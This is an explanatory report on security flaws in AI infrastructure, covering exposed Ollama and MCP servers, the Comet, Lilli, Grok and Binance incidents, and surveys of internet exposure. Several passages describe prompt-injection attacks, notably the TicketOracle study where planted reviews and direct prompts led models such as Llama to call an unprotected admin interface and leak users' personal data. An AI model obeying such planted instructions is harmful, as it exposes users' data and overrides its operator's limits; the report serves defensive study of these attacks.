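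Security companies scanned the internet for OpenClaw in early 2026 and counted tens of thousands of exposed control panels. Exposure is a different problem from CVE-2026-25253. A stranger can do little with an exposed panel that has a strong token and runs the latest version. The flaw also affected people who had kept OpenClaw off the internet, and internet scans could not count them.

### Extensions inside an AI browser

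An AI browser has an assistant that can read pages and act on them for the user. One example is Comet, made by the AI search company Perplexity. Part of Comet's assistant consists of preinstalled *extensions*, small programs that add functions to a browser.

A browser extension may be able to read every page the user visits, but it normally can't start a program on the computer unless the user has installed separate software that allows this. In November 2025 SquareX, a browser security company, reported that an interface in Comet let the browser's built-in extensions start local MCP servers, and therefore run commands.

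SquareX demonstrated an attack on the Comet browser using a malicious extension that impersonated one of Comet's own. The extension inserted code into a Perplexity page, and that code made the browser's built-in assistant start a program the researchers had chosen.

Perplexity rejected the report as false. It said that the user would have to turn on developer mode and install the malicious extension by hand, and that Comet asks for consent before it uses a local MCP server. SquareX disputed this and later said that an update to Comet had disabled the interface.

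Perplexity's objection to the demonstration is a good one, because someone who can persuade a user to install malicious software by hand has easier ways to take over a computer. But it doesn't answer SquareX's concern about the interface itself. An attacker who found a flaw in Perplexity's website, or broke into the company, would not need the victim to install anything. In most browsers such an attacker would be confined to web pages, but in Comet they might have been able to start programs on users' computers.

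### Who should guard MCP's commands?

When an application starts an MCP server on its own machine, the two exchange messages through the server's standard input and output, the channels a program uses for typed text. This opens no port, so a malicious web page can't connect to the server directly. In that respect, it is safer than the helpers in the Inspector and the Claude Code extension.

An application that starts an MCP server needs the command for doing so in its settings. When the owner of a laptop writes those settings, this gives them no new powers, since they can already run any command there. But if the application accepts settings over a network, anyone who can submit them can run a program on someone else's machine, as happened with the MCP Inspector's proxy and LiteLLM's test endpoints. Honeypots have also recorded attacks on MCP servers.

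In 2026 the security company OX Security argued that this is a flaw in MCP itself. Anthropic replied that the behaviour is expected and that each application's developers have to control where its commands come from.

The argument for changing MCP is that many products share its code. Anthropic publishes libraries for connecting to MCP servers, and when a library starts any program it is given, each developer has to notice the danger separately. A safeguard in the library would reach the products built on it with their next update.

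The right safeguard is unclear. Any program can be an MCP server, so the library can't detect a malicious command by inspecting it. A list of permitted programs would have to include Python and other tools that developers use to launch servers, and these tools can run almost any code. Langflow's lists of forbidden components failed for a similar reason. The library could refuse to start a program until the developer confirms in the code that strangers can't supply the command. That might prevent some oversights, but a developer in a hurry could confirm it without checking.

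The MCP Inspector case partly supports both Anthropic and OX Security. The Inspector's developers worked at Anthropic, which designed MCP, and they still let strangers send commands to the proxy, so it seems optimistic to expect every other developer to remember the danger. But Anthropic fixed the flaw without changing the protocol. It kept the Inspector's ability to start programs and added checks on who could request this. Anthropic is probably right about where the check belongs, and OX Security has good reason to doubt that developers will add it without help.

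The dispute resembles the one over Ray, whose developers eventually made their default stricter without conceding that the old default was a vulnerability. Anthropic could do the same with its libraries.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves stole about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed a North Korean group, and North Korea denied it. An internal AI tool had some part in the attack, but the attackers first got in with malware.

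The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that develops the wallets holding Binance's cryptocurrency downloaded a tampered installer for a popular AI coding tool. According to AsiaOne's *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $8b attack* (2026), a Reuters report, the attackers had advertised the installer above the real tool in search results. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials, but the attackers had already learned who worked on the wallet team.

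In September, a second engineer, who was looking for a new job, interviewed with a fake company. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, reports that the interviewers told the engineer to download a coding assignment, which contained malware. Binance's security software did not detect it. The attackers could then reach Binance's systems from the engineer's computer and replace legitimate tools with malicious ones.

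On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' machines. Nine days later, they ran a script from one of these machines with credentials stolen from the other developer. The first transfers emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, and the theft lasted almost four hours. Binance and its partners froze about $2.85 billion.

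Binance has not said what the AI tool was for, which permissions it had, or how it helped the attackers move between computers. Its list of the attackers' techniques includes "compromised internal AI tooling", which suggests that they had altered the tool, perhaps by replacing it, as they could other tools. Reuters writes that the attackers used an internal AI tool, which could equally mean that the tool worked normally and they had a valid login. Binance's first statement, the *Security Incident Update* of 30 October, mentions an engineer's compromised laptop but no AI tool.

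Without those details, nobody outside the investigation can tell whether the tool had a flaw like the Inspector's. It may have accepted commands without checking the sender, or it may have checked logins correctly and the attackers used a stolen one. The attackers may also have instructed the tool's model in ordinary language, which would make the incident more about the model than the software around it.

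In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal says the only new element in the attack was the victim's own AI tool. The other steps, including the fake recruiter and the reused credentials, are familiar from earlier thefts, and Segal thinks none of them required an AI model. Segal runs a company that sells software that detects suspicious activity in video calls and has no inside knowledge of the investigation, but this reading is consistent with what Binance has disclosed.

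Segal's main advice is to run unfamiliar code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. Had the engineer done this, the coding assignment would have had no access to the work computer or to the AI tool that the attackers reached from it. Binance has replaced the affected devices and hired a security company to check its findings.

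## How does this differ from attacking the model's inputs?

A customer using the support assistant controls only what the model reads, such as a message or a photograph of the broken kettle. That is enough to attack the model's inputs. The attacker uses the web chat like any other customer and tries to make the model do something its operator doesn't want.

There are three main kinds of input attack. In *prompt injection*, the attacker either types hostile instructions into the chat (direct injection) or leaves them in a document or web page that the model reads later (indirect injection). A *jailbreak* gets a model to produce something its developer has trained or instructed it to refuse, such as abusive text. An *adversarial example* is an input with small, calculated changes that make a model give a wrong answer. For example, altering a few pixels in a way no person would notice might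 make an image model classify a broken kettle as undamaged.

The categories of input attack overlap. *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2023) counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Some jailbreaks use calculated strings of characters, which makes them adversarial examples too.

Attacks on inputs differ from entry through an interface in several ways:

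| | Attack on the model's inputs | Entry through an interface |
|---|---|---|
| What makes the mistake | The model, which obeys or misreads hostile input | The software around it, which accepts a request without the right check |
| Access needed | A way to put text, pictures or sound in front of the model | A network route to the endpoint, sometimes with a login or a victim's browser |
| Reliability | Varies with the model, the wording and chance | Usually works every time on a vulnerable version or setting |
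| Gain | False answers, and misuse of the tools the model has | The powers of the interface, often over every user |
| Log | A conversation and perhaps some tool calls | Requests to unusual addresses, logins, changed settings |
| Fix | Better training, fewer tools and checks on the model's actions | The missing check, a safer default or a closed port |

A successful prompt injection appears in a web server's log as an ordinary chat request. To recognise it, an investigator needs the stored conversation and a record of the model's tool use. A stranger's call to an administrative endpoint stands out more because only a few people should use it. However, an intruder who can run code on the machine may be able to delete the log.

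### Exact fixes and partial ones

A missing login has an exact fix. Once LiteLLM required the administrator role for previewing a tool server, the gateway rejected ordinary keys however the request was worded. If developers overlook a second route to the same function, they can add the same check there when they find it.

Nobody has found a complete fix for prompt injection. A model receives its operator's instructions and the customer's message as one sequence of text, and has to work out from the content which parts to obey. Training improves that judgement but doesn't give the model a rule that is always right.

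*From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) tested how far instructions to the model can make up for missing checks. The researchers built TicketOracle, a chat assistant for concert tickets whose only tool fetched any web address the model gave it. An administrative interface on the same machine had no password and listened only on 127.0.0.1, so the assistant could connect to it but outsiders couldn't. In April 2026 the researchers tried to make seven models call this interface and other local ports, with ten attempts for each kind of attack.

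Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, complied with every attempt at all four direct attacks, which included reading users' records and deleting data. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 never did. Gemini 3 Pro never helped the attacker find open ports, but it made an unauthorised change in all ten attempts.

The researchers then added rules to the system prompt that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. After that, every direct attack failed. For an indirect attack, they planted a concert review claiming that the list had been extended to include the administrative interface. When an ordinary user asked what people thought of the concert, Llama acted on the review ten times out of ten and included users' personal details in its answer.

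Without the rules, Llama had followed the instructions in a planted review only six times out of ten, so Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian write that the rules "amplified" the attack. This doesn't follow, because they also seem to have rewritten the review to mention the list, and the better wording may account for the whole increase. The result does show that a list of permitted addresses gives little protection if an attacker can get the model to add to it.

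The perfect scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 are encouraging, but ten attempts are too few to show that an attack never works. An attack with a 25 percent chance of success per attempt would still fail ten times in a row about 6 percent of the time. The attempts also took place in a single conversation, where earlier refusals probably made later ones more likely.

The test system had exact fixes, but they were outside the model. The application could have built each address itself from the name of a concert, and the administrative interface could have required a login. Even if an attacker had deceived the model, its request for the users' records would then have returned nothing.

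### A hostile ticket and an intruder in the gateway

Suppose an attacker submits a support ticket with a hidden instruction to reveal other customers' orders. The possible harm depends on the assistant's tools. An assistant that can only search the returns policy cannot reveal any orders. One that can look up any order by number may disclose another customer's address, and one that can issue refunds may pay the attacker.

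Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a real case of the second kind. A chatbot gave customers' email addresses and delivery details to anyone who supplied an order number, and the order numbers were predictable. The mistake was mostly in the lookup function behind the model, which didn't check whether the order belonged to the person asking, as in the McHire case.

A ticket can't give the assistant a tool it lacks. The ticket's effects also tend to stay within one conversation, unless the system stores the text where the model will read it again. In an earlier experiment that the two researchers describe, a single hostile database record could make a chatbot tell later users that there were no job postings.

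An intruder in the gateway's control plane can add instructions to every request, change routes and keys, or alter the replies, as in Obsidian Security's demonstration. These changes don't require tricking the model, and each one affects all customers at once and lasts until somebody reverses it.

An attack through the model's inputs can do more harm than access to an interface. For example, a malicious support ticket to an assistant that can issue unlimited refunds could cost the company more than an open page that displays the server's temperature.

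### McKinsey's Lilli

Employees of the consulting firm McKinsey use an AI assistant called Lilli to search the firm's research and discuss their work. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that in February 2026 the security start-up set an autonomous AI agent to break into Lilli without a password or inside knowledge. CodeWall says the agent had read and write access to the whole production database within two hours.

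The agent found public documentation for more than 200 of Lilli's endpoints, 22 of which required no login. One of the 22 stored users' searches in the database and allowed *SQL injection*, in which an attacker gets a database to run commands hidden in a request. Lilli's developers had taken the usual precaution of treating the text of each search as data, but they pasted the request's field names directly into a database command. A web page normally sets those names, but anyone who writes their own request can choose them. The database's error messages helped the agent work out the structure of the command in 15 attempts.

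CodeWall counted 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts that it could access. It also found 95 configurations for Lilli's models, including system prompts, in the same database. An attacker could therefore have used the injection to rewrite the instructions Lilli followed for every consultant. CodeWall writes that this was possible but does not report changing any instructions.

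McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said the firm had fixed it within hours. McKinsey and an outside forensics company found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data. The statement gives no figures and doesn't mention the system prompts.

The two accounts can both be true. An intruder can count messages without reading them, and the employee search histories that CodeWall describes reading may not qualify as client data. *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026), a commentary by an outsider, finds the vulnerability credible but the claimed scale not fully evidenced. D'Angelo notes in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that CodeWall did not publish its exact requests, so outsiders can't check whether the injection could have changed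 the prompts, which is the most alarming part of the story. CodeWall also sells automated security testing, so it benefits from a dramatic account.

CodeWall's claim that a modified prompt "leaves no log trail" is too strong, because a database can record every change to a table and the web server can record the request that caused it. It is more plausible that nobody would have looked for the change, since few companies compare their live prompts with an approved copy.

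In CodeWall's account, the agent did not need to deceive Lilli's model. Rajat Rai, a security director quoted by The Stack, called the problems "Classic AppSec [application security] failures that just happened to reach an AI system". Rai considered the writable prompts more serious than stolen data, because an attacker could have used them to change the advice every consultant received.

### The change to Grok's prompt

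Somebody made such a change to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI blamed an unauthorised modification to Grok's prompt, made at about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time.

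According to Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts*, xAI did not say who was responsible but did say that the change had bypassed its review process. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the company promised safeguards to stop employees from changing Grok without review. This strongly suggests that whoever made the change had inside access, and nothing in xAI's explanation points to an outside break-in.

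Grok's model followed its system prompt, as it should, but the prompt contained an instruction that xAI had not approved. Training the model to resist prompt injection would not have helped, because that training teaches a model to prioritize its operator's instructions over other text.

The company also began publishing Grok's system prompts. That lets outsiders review the official version, but another secret change would be exposed only if someone compared the published text with the prompt in use.

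### When the application runs the model's code

The boundary is less clear when an application asks a model to write a program and then runs it. If a user asks for the average price in a spreadsheet, the model may write a few lines of Python for the application to run. An attacker can ask for a harmful program instead. The attack arrives as a prompt, but it does damage because that program runs with the application's permissions.

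Liu and colleagues made an early systematic study of this problem. They examined 11 frameworks, the code libraries that developers use to build such applications. Their tool, LLMSmith, started from the Python functions that execute code and traced backwards through their callers to functions that an application developer would use. It found 51 of these call chains. The researchers checked them by hand and identified 20 flaws, of which 19 allowed remote code execution and one allowed an attacker to read and write files.

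A prompt could trigger 17 of the 20 flaws, and a malicious file could trigger two. The remaining one needed only a direct request to Langflow's code checker, the endpoint that accepted code without a login until 2025.

The researchers also tested 51 applications that seemed likely to have such flaws. They first checked whether each one really executed code, because a model may invent a convincing result. They asked for answers that a model of the time could hardly produce without running a program, such as the hash of a random string (a long series of characters derived from it). Twenty applications passed this test.

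Liu and colleagues managed to run their own code on 16 of the 51 applications and to attack the database of one more. On 14 they could take lasting control of the server. Seven of the 16 ran the code on request. For another seven, the researchers had to persuade the model to ignore its restrictions, and for two they had to get the code past the application's own limits.

These figures don't show how common the problem was, because the researchers had selected likely targets. Of the 34 applications where the attack failed, 13 weren't working properly and 10 couldn't run code, so those failures had nothing to do with security. Only two applications had a protective measure that stopped the attack. They ran the model's code in the user's own browser, so an attacker could harm only their own computer.

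Models have become better at refusing suspicious requests since then, but applications still make the same mistake. Langflow's Agentic Assistant writes new components from a user's description. The US National Vulnerability Database's March 2026 entry *CVE-2026-33873* explains that Langflow executed the model's code while checking whether it was valid. Version 1.9.0 fixed this, but in August, IBM's *Langflow OSS is affected by arbitrary code execution in component generation* disclosed that versions up to 1.10.3 still ran the assistant's code during validation, before the user had approved it.

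A third flaw in the assistant, CVE-2026-110193, followed in October. The Hacker News reports that someone with a low-privileged account could make the assistant "generate or submit" code that runs operating-system commands on the server. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8, and IBM's only fix is version 1.13.0.

The word "submit" leaves open whether the attacker has to influence the model at all. Langflow normally lets users write Python, so this flaw probably matters most where an operator has tried to stop them. Running code before approval also endangers employees with no bad intentions. If an employee asks the assistant to build a component from a stranger's document, instructions hidden in the document could lead the model to write harmful code, which Langflow would run before the employee saw it.

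### When a file attacks the software before the model sees it

An attack can also arrive through the chat without reaching the model. Suppose the support assistant accepts videos of broken kettles. The inference server first uses ordinary media software to decode each file, which means turning its compressed data into pictures.

GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) describes an attack on vLLM that takes advantage of this in two steps:

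1. The attacker sends an invalid image. The imaging library reports an error, and vLLM returns the error message to the sender. The message includes an address in the server's memory.
2. The attacker sends a link to a specially made video. The decoder writes more data than it has set aside space for and overwrites the memory next to it. The attacker can use this to run commands on the server.

The error message matters because operating systems place a program's data at random addresses, so an attacker normally doesn't know which part of memory to target. According to MITRE's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026), the leaked address reduced the possibilities from four billion to about eight. Developers might use the address to investigate a failed upload, but exposing it removed most of the protection against a separate flaw.

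The attack worked against vLLM servers that ran video models on version 0.8.3 or later, until version 0.14.1 fixed the flaw. vLLM requires no API key by default, and according to GitLab, the attack is feasible even with a key set. The official record listed no known exploitation on 3 February 2026, the day after the flaw became public.

The attacker has no more access than a customer who sends a prompt injection, but training the model can't protect against this attack because the decoder fails before the model receives anything. vLLM's developers had to repair their software instead. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3408* reports that they removed memory addresses from errors in the part of vLLM that accepts requests in OpenAI's format, but missed the part that accepts Anthropic's format, which still leaked them. The remaining leak has a severity score of only 5.3 because an attacker would need a second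 flaw to run code.

### Is the distinction useless if attackers combine both?

TicketOracle is a good argument against separating the two kinds of attack. The attacker used prompt injection to reach an administrative interface that had no password, and either weakness would have been much less useful alone.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe another combination, which the security company Snyk demonstrated on an MCP server that let coding assistants manage a company's Amazon cloud account. Anyone who could send the server a command for Amazon's software could attach a second, unrelated command, and the server would run both (CVE-2025-5277). The server often ran on a developer's own computer, where an attacker couldn't connect to it. But the attacker could hide an instruction in a code file. If the developer showed that file to the coding assistant, the model might attach the attacker's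 command to its next legitimate request.

An attacker can also do the reverse and use a software flaw to plant text for the model. In a scenario the two researchers describe but did not test, an AI browser keeps a memory of facts about its user. A malicious page uses cross-site request forgery to add a false payment address to that memory. Days later, the user asks the assistant where to send money and receives the attacker's address.

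It is therefore often pointless to argue about whether a whole incident was a prompt injection or a software flaw. The distinction is useful for deciding what to repair, because fixing one vulnerability leaves the other in place. Even if TicketOracle's administrative interface had required a login, a hostile review could have made the assistant give false information about the concert.

The same applies to the Amazon tool. Once its developers stop it from running attached commands, an attacker can't use it to start arbitrary programs on the user's computer. But a deceived model could still send a valid command that deletes the company's files. To prevent that, the company would have to limit what the tool's cloud credentials allow or require a person to approve each deletion.

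## How is exposure found, and how much of it is there?

The company in the example might believe that strangers can reach only its web chat. It can check this by examining its machines from the internet, as an attacker would, or by reading their settings and code from inside. Researchers measuring how common exposure is across the whole internet have to work mostly from outside.

### Searching from outside

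IPv4, the older of the internet's two addressing systems, has about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough that one organisation can try a port on all of them. Search engines such as Shodan, Censys and FOFA do this repeatedly and store the replies. Anyone can then search for machines running a type of software without contacting them.

The search engines recognise software by a *fingerprint*, a set of details in its replies. Hou and colleagues searched FOFA for 15 AI tools by their usual ports, words in their web pages or page titles, labels in their reply headers and, in some cases, their icons. They tested the searches on known installations and checked some of the results by hand.

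A fingerprint can be too narrow. Hou and colleagues counted only 365 Ray servers because they looked for Ray Serve, the component that serves models, on port 8000. Oligo Security's search later that year for anything resembling Ray returned more than 230,000 addresses. A fingerprint can also be too broad. FOFA returned 28,445 results for a chat program called Jan, which Hou and colleagues identified partly by its name in the page title. Jan is also a common first name and an abbreviation for January, so some of these pages may have nothing to do with AI.

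Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting and Expanding the IPv6 Periphery*, reduced such errors by checking each machine in three stages:

1. They tested whether the machine accepted connections on a tool's usual port.
2. They sent a web request and compared the reply with the tool's fingerprint.
3. They asked for details that only a working AI tool would have, such as a list of its models.

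Passing the first stage alone is weak evidence that a machine is running the tool, since many unrelated programs use port 8000. A machine that passes all three stages is almost certainly running it and giving information to strangers, unless it is a decoy.

Xie and colleagues applied this method to IPv6, the newer addressing system, which has too many addresses to try them all. They chose blocks belonging to 164 internet providers and abandoned a block after two minutes without a reply. They found 281.9 million devices in 73 countries and regions, tested them for seven AI tools, and confirmed one exposed Ollama server.

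The devices in the study were mainly routers and similar equipment at the edge of a network, and few people run a language model on a router. The study did not cover the computers behind them or servers in data centres, which are more likely to run one, so the result doesn't show that exposure is rare on IPv6.

Researchers can also search by domain name. When an organisation gets a certificate for an encrypted website, the issuer normally records the site's name in a public log. Marr, in *From enterprise chatbots to gooner caves*, describes how the security company Intruder searched these logs for names that suggested AI and found just over two million hosts, with about a million services to scan. The search missed every server without a domain name. Such servers are common, and more than 210,000 of the services that Hou and colleagues found had no valid domain.

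None of these searches can find a gateway that is open to everyone on an office network but closed to the internet. They also miss helper programs on developers' laptops that a malicious web page could reach through the browser.

### Looking from inside

An *asset inventory* lists an organisation's machines and the software on them, often using records from its cloud accounts. It can include servers that no outside scan would reach. For example, SiliconANGLE (2026) reports Wiz figures showing that at least 80 percent of cloud environments contained MCP servers, but only 5 percent had one exposed to the internet. An inventory can miss a trial that an employee runs on a private account, though an outside search might find it.

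A *configuration check* compares a program's settings with a list of known mistakes, such as a missing master key or a listening address of 0.0.0.0. Security scanners can also test for the resulting exposure. According to *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a 2026 blog post, Tenable's Nessus scanner has a check for Ollama servers that require no login, and rates the problem 10 out of 10. Such checks find only mistakes that somebody has already described. They can also miss two settings that are reasonable separately but unsafe together.

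To look for mistakes that nobody has described yet, developers can list every *route* an application offers. A route connects an address on the server to the function that handles requests to it. They can call each route without a login, then with an ordinary user's key, and compare the results with what those callers should be able to do. On LiteLLM, this could have revealed that an ordinary key was enough to preview a tool server. Documentation often leaves out internal routes, so it is a poor substitute for the list.

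Testing who can call each route finds a missing access check on a whole function more easily than a mistake inside the function. LiteLLM's connection-test route required an administrator's key, so it would have passed such a test. Its flaw was in how it handled an address and a reference to a secret inside the request.

Developers can find that kind of flaw by analyzing source code, tracing data from the point where a user supplies it to a function that runs code, opens a file or contacts another server. Liu and colleagues' tool, LLMSmith, worked backward from such functions. A tracing tool can raise false alarms, and it can lose track of data that passes through a database or another program. It also can't detect whether anyone has put the software on the internet.

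Source code can explain why a scan finds exposed servers. Marr's team noticed many servers that looked freshly installed and had no login. They read the source code of some of the products and learned that authentication was off by default. Within a couple of days of more research, they also found a way to run their own code in one popular AI project.

In a *penetration test*, a company permits testers to attack its systems. Good testers can exploit several small mistakes together, as the SRLabs researchers did when a debug page led them to an administrator's password. But they find only what they have the time and imagination to try. Escape's testers, for example, missed that LiteLLM's preview endpoint could start programs.

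Test results can also go out of date quickly. Marr reports that over 90 percent of sampled installations of one AI tool had serious known vulnerabilities. A week later, someone had discovered a new way to run code in the tool, and none of the installations had a fix for it.

### How far may a researcher probe?

A company can authorise tests of its own systems, but a researcher surveying the internet has no permission from the owners. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits accessing a computer "without authorization" but does not define the phrase, so it is open to argument whether the Act covers access to a server that requires no login. In 2022 the US Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't prevent a private lawsuit or bind other countries. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act, liability depends on whether someone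 knew that their access was unauthorised, so a missing password is not a complete defence.

Researchers also set their own limits. They can look up a server's stored reply in Shodan without contacting the server. Requesting a list of its models requires contact, and having it generate text also uses the owner's processors and electricity.

Hou and colleagues say they sent only read-only requests and did not try to bypass logins. But they also report response rates for Ollama's functions that generate text and delete models. A valid deletion request would not be read-only, so they presumably sent requests that could not succeed, although the paper doesn't explain this.

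Marr's team sent the word "Hello" to Ollama servers. Some replies suggested that the server handled medical conversations or managed a company's cloud systems. The researchers decided it would be wrong to explore further. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* describes listing the models on other people's servers but testing deletion only on a private one.

Researchers may also be unable to warn the owner. SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a study of exposed Ollama servers done with Censys, could not classify the network for 16 to 19 percent of its observations, depending on the method. Even when the network is known, a home internet provider may not pass on a warning. LeakIX's *12,000 Ollama Instances Exposed* (2026) publishes search results in which owners can look for their own servers and ask to have them removed from the results, though attackers can presumably search them too.

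### Ollama's default address

Ollama accounts for most of the large counts, so its default settings matter. Ollama's documentation and SentinelLABS give the default address as 127.0.0.1, but SecurityWeek reports the security company Cyera's claim that Ollama listens on all network interfaces. Hou and colleagues made a similar claim.

How the operator installed Ollama explains most of the contradiction. Wiz explains that a standard Linux installation listens on the local address, while an installation in Docker, a popular program for running containers, listens on 0.0.0.0.

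A container normally has its own network connections, including its own 127.0.0.1. If Ollama listened only on that address, programs outside the container could not connect to it, so the container version has to listen on more addresses. The operator then *publishes* a port, which makes Docker forward requests from a port on the machine to one in the container.

The command in Ollama's *Docker* instructions publishes port 11434 without naming an address, so Docker forwards requests that arrive at any of the machine's addresses. Docker's *Port publishing and mapping* calls this "insecure by default" and warns that it makes the port available to the outside world. An operator can restrict the port to 127.0.0.1, but before Docker version 28.0.0, other machines on the same local network segment could sometimes still reach it.

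The machine's own firewall may not block these requests. Baeldung, a programming tutorial site, demonstrates that requests to a published port can bypass a firewall rule that blocks all incoming traffic, because Docker handles them under its own rules. An operator could check the firewall, see that it is set to block everything and still have an open Ollama server. A firewall outside the machine, such as a cloud provider's or a home router's, can still block the requests.

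An ordinary Ollama installation is therefore closed to other machines by default, while one that follows the container instructions is open to any machine that can reach it. Neither has a login. LeakIX reports that users have asked for one since October 2023. In September 2024 Ollama's founder rejected a working contribution that added one, and suggested putting a proxy in front of Ollama to check passwords.

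Ollama's developers argue that organisations have different login systems and that existing proxies support them. LeakIX replies that "nobody does it" and calls the decision negligence. Its scan shows that thousands of operators have not added a proxy, but it can't show that nobody has, because servers behind a working proxy do not appear among the open ones.

### What the main surveys found

Hou and colleagues found 320,102 services on 20 April 2025, of which 155,423 were Ollama. They then sent requests to a sample of each tool's servers without logging in. The table gives results for some of the tools. "Answered" means at least one request succeeded.

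| Tool | Services found | Servers in sample | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 155,423 | 384 | 309 (80%) |
| Open WebUI | 37,242 | 381 | 2 (0.5%) |
| Jupyter | 24,531 | 379 | 53 (14%) |
| ComfyUI | 15,219 | 375 | 42 (11%) |
| Gradio | 9,729 | 370 | 60 (16%) |
| vLLM | 6,077 | 362 | 10 (3%) |
| llama.cpp | 4,234 | 353 | 36 (10%) |

Open WebUI, a chat page that people often use with Ollama, is the best example of a product that is exposed but rarely open. It has the second-highest count in the survey, but nearly every sampled server refused the requests.

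Multiplying each tool's share by its total gives a rough estimate of 133,000 services that would have given some response, well under half of the headline figure. About 125,000 of them would be Ollama servers, so the survey is mostly evidence about Ollama and much weaker evidence about AI software in general.

A server can respond to a stranger without letting them do anything useful. The Jupyter servers returned their version number, but none of the 19 functions for files and running sessions responded. An attacker could use the version number to look for known flaws, but could not run code on those servers simply by sending a request.

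Of the sampled Ollama servers, 75 percent listed their models, 57 percent responded to requests for text, and only 28 percent responded to a deletion request. Hou and colleagues suggest that some operators had partly locked their servers down. Ollama has no access controls, so those operators would have needed to put something in front of it. The way the researchers sent the requests may explain more of the difference. Only 2 percent of the servers disclosed their version number, and operators have less reason to block that than deletion.

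The SentinelLABS study, published in January 2026, followed Ollama servers for 293 days and recorded 175,108 hosts in 130 countries. Most of them did not stay at the same address for long. The researchers saw 36 percent of the hosts only once. About 23,000 hosts, or 13 percent, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for 76 percent of all observations.

The steady group better indicates how many servers an attacker could rely on. SentinelLABS also identified 5,000 hosts with advanced functions and an average uptime of 87 percent.

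Nearly half of the hosts advertised *tool calling*, which lets a model request an outside function, such as a calendar search. Ollama reports this support whether or not anyone has connected a tool, so the figure shows how many servers had a suitable model, and the number with dangerous tools attached is unknown. SentinelLABS treats the figure as a sign that the servers can execute code and use other systems, but it is weaker evidence than that. Ollama normally passes a model's tool request back to the program that sent the prompt, and that program decides whether to run it. A stranger who sends the prompt would therefore get the request back and gain no access to the owner's calendar.

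Marr's survey found more than 5,200 Ollama servers, of which 1,652, or about 31 percent, answered "Hello". It found far fewer open servers for other products: 92 of more than 2,650 for Flowise (an agent builder), 25 of more than 300 for Langflow, and 24 of more than 12,000 for Open WebUI. The Open WebUI result agrees well with Hou and colleagues' sample, though the two studies found their servers in different ways.

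The two surveys disagree about Ollama, partly because they measured different things. Hou and colleagues counted any successful request, whereas Marr's team counted a server only if a model replied. Marr writes that the team sent "Hello" to servers that had listed a model. If those servers gave the list to a stranger, they were already partly open. Some of those that didn't reply may have been overloaded or had a model that failed to load. The servers in Marr's survey also had names and certificates, so their operators may have been more likely to set up a proxy with a login.

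Marr compares the 31 percent with 18 percent in a Cisco study from September 2025 and concludes that the problem is growing. But Cisco found servers through Shodan, while Marr's team searched for names, so the difference may come from the search method.

### Why the counts disagree

Researchers have published very different totals for Ollama alone:

| Source | Date | What it counted | Servers |
|---|---|---|---|
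| Hou and colleagues | April 2025 | Matches on FOFA | 155,423 |
| Cisco | September 2025 | Matches on Shodan | 1,139 |
| SentinelLABS | January 2026 | All hosts seen over 293 days | 175,108 |
| LeakIX | February 2026 | Servers open without a login | 12,269 |
| *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* | April 2026 | Matches on Shodan | Over 25,000 |
| Marr | 2026 | Servers with AI-related names | Over 5,200 |
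| Cyera | May 2026 | Internet-facing servers | About 300,000 |

The two Shodan counts used the same search, and the second, made seven months later, was 22 times the first. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* attributes part of the increase, but not all of it, to Shodan's improved ability to recognise Ollama. That improvement may explain most of the increase, because FOFA had already found more than 155,000 servers five months before Cisco found 1,139 with Shodan, so Shodan was probably missing nearly all of them.

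Repeated counts by one organisation are better evidence of growth. eSecurity Planet's *Censys Finds AI/LLM Tool Exposures Up More Than 60%* reports that Censys found more than 294,000 addresses with at least one of 43 AI tools in 2026, up from about 183,000 in October 2025. Langflow exposures grew by 169 percent and LiteLLM exposures by 97 percent. Better fingerprints could also have contributed to the overall rise.

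Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026), an advisory about a flaw that leaks an Ollama server's memory, puts the number of exposed Ollama servers at about 300,000. That is more than Censys found for all 43 tools together, so Cyera's figure is hard to accept without more detail. The two companies may have counted over different periods or counted different things, such as addresses and individual services.

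The length of a study affects how many servers it counts. Many home connections change address, so SentinelLABS may have counted the same computer more than once over 293 days. By one of its classifications, 56 percent of the hosts were on the kind of network that serves homes and offices. A one-day count avoids double counting but misses computers that were switched off that day.

One machine can also appear many times in a single search. Hou and colleagues found 6,206 services under one domain, all on two IP addresses. They attribute such clusters to automated hosting from a common template. A server that gives the same reply to every request, or a set of decoys, could produce the same pattern. These clusters mostly involved tools other than Ollama, so the total of 320,102 is more doubtful than the Ollama figure.

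Decoys, or honeypots, can inflate any count of exposed systems because a good one has the same fingerprint as the real software. Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure* lists LiteLLM, Flowise, Langflow and Ollama among the products the company imitates with honeypots, and other security companies run their own. Most of the results in Wiz's August scan for LiteLLM were decoys or test systems, so the total is a poor estimate of the number of real gateways.

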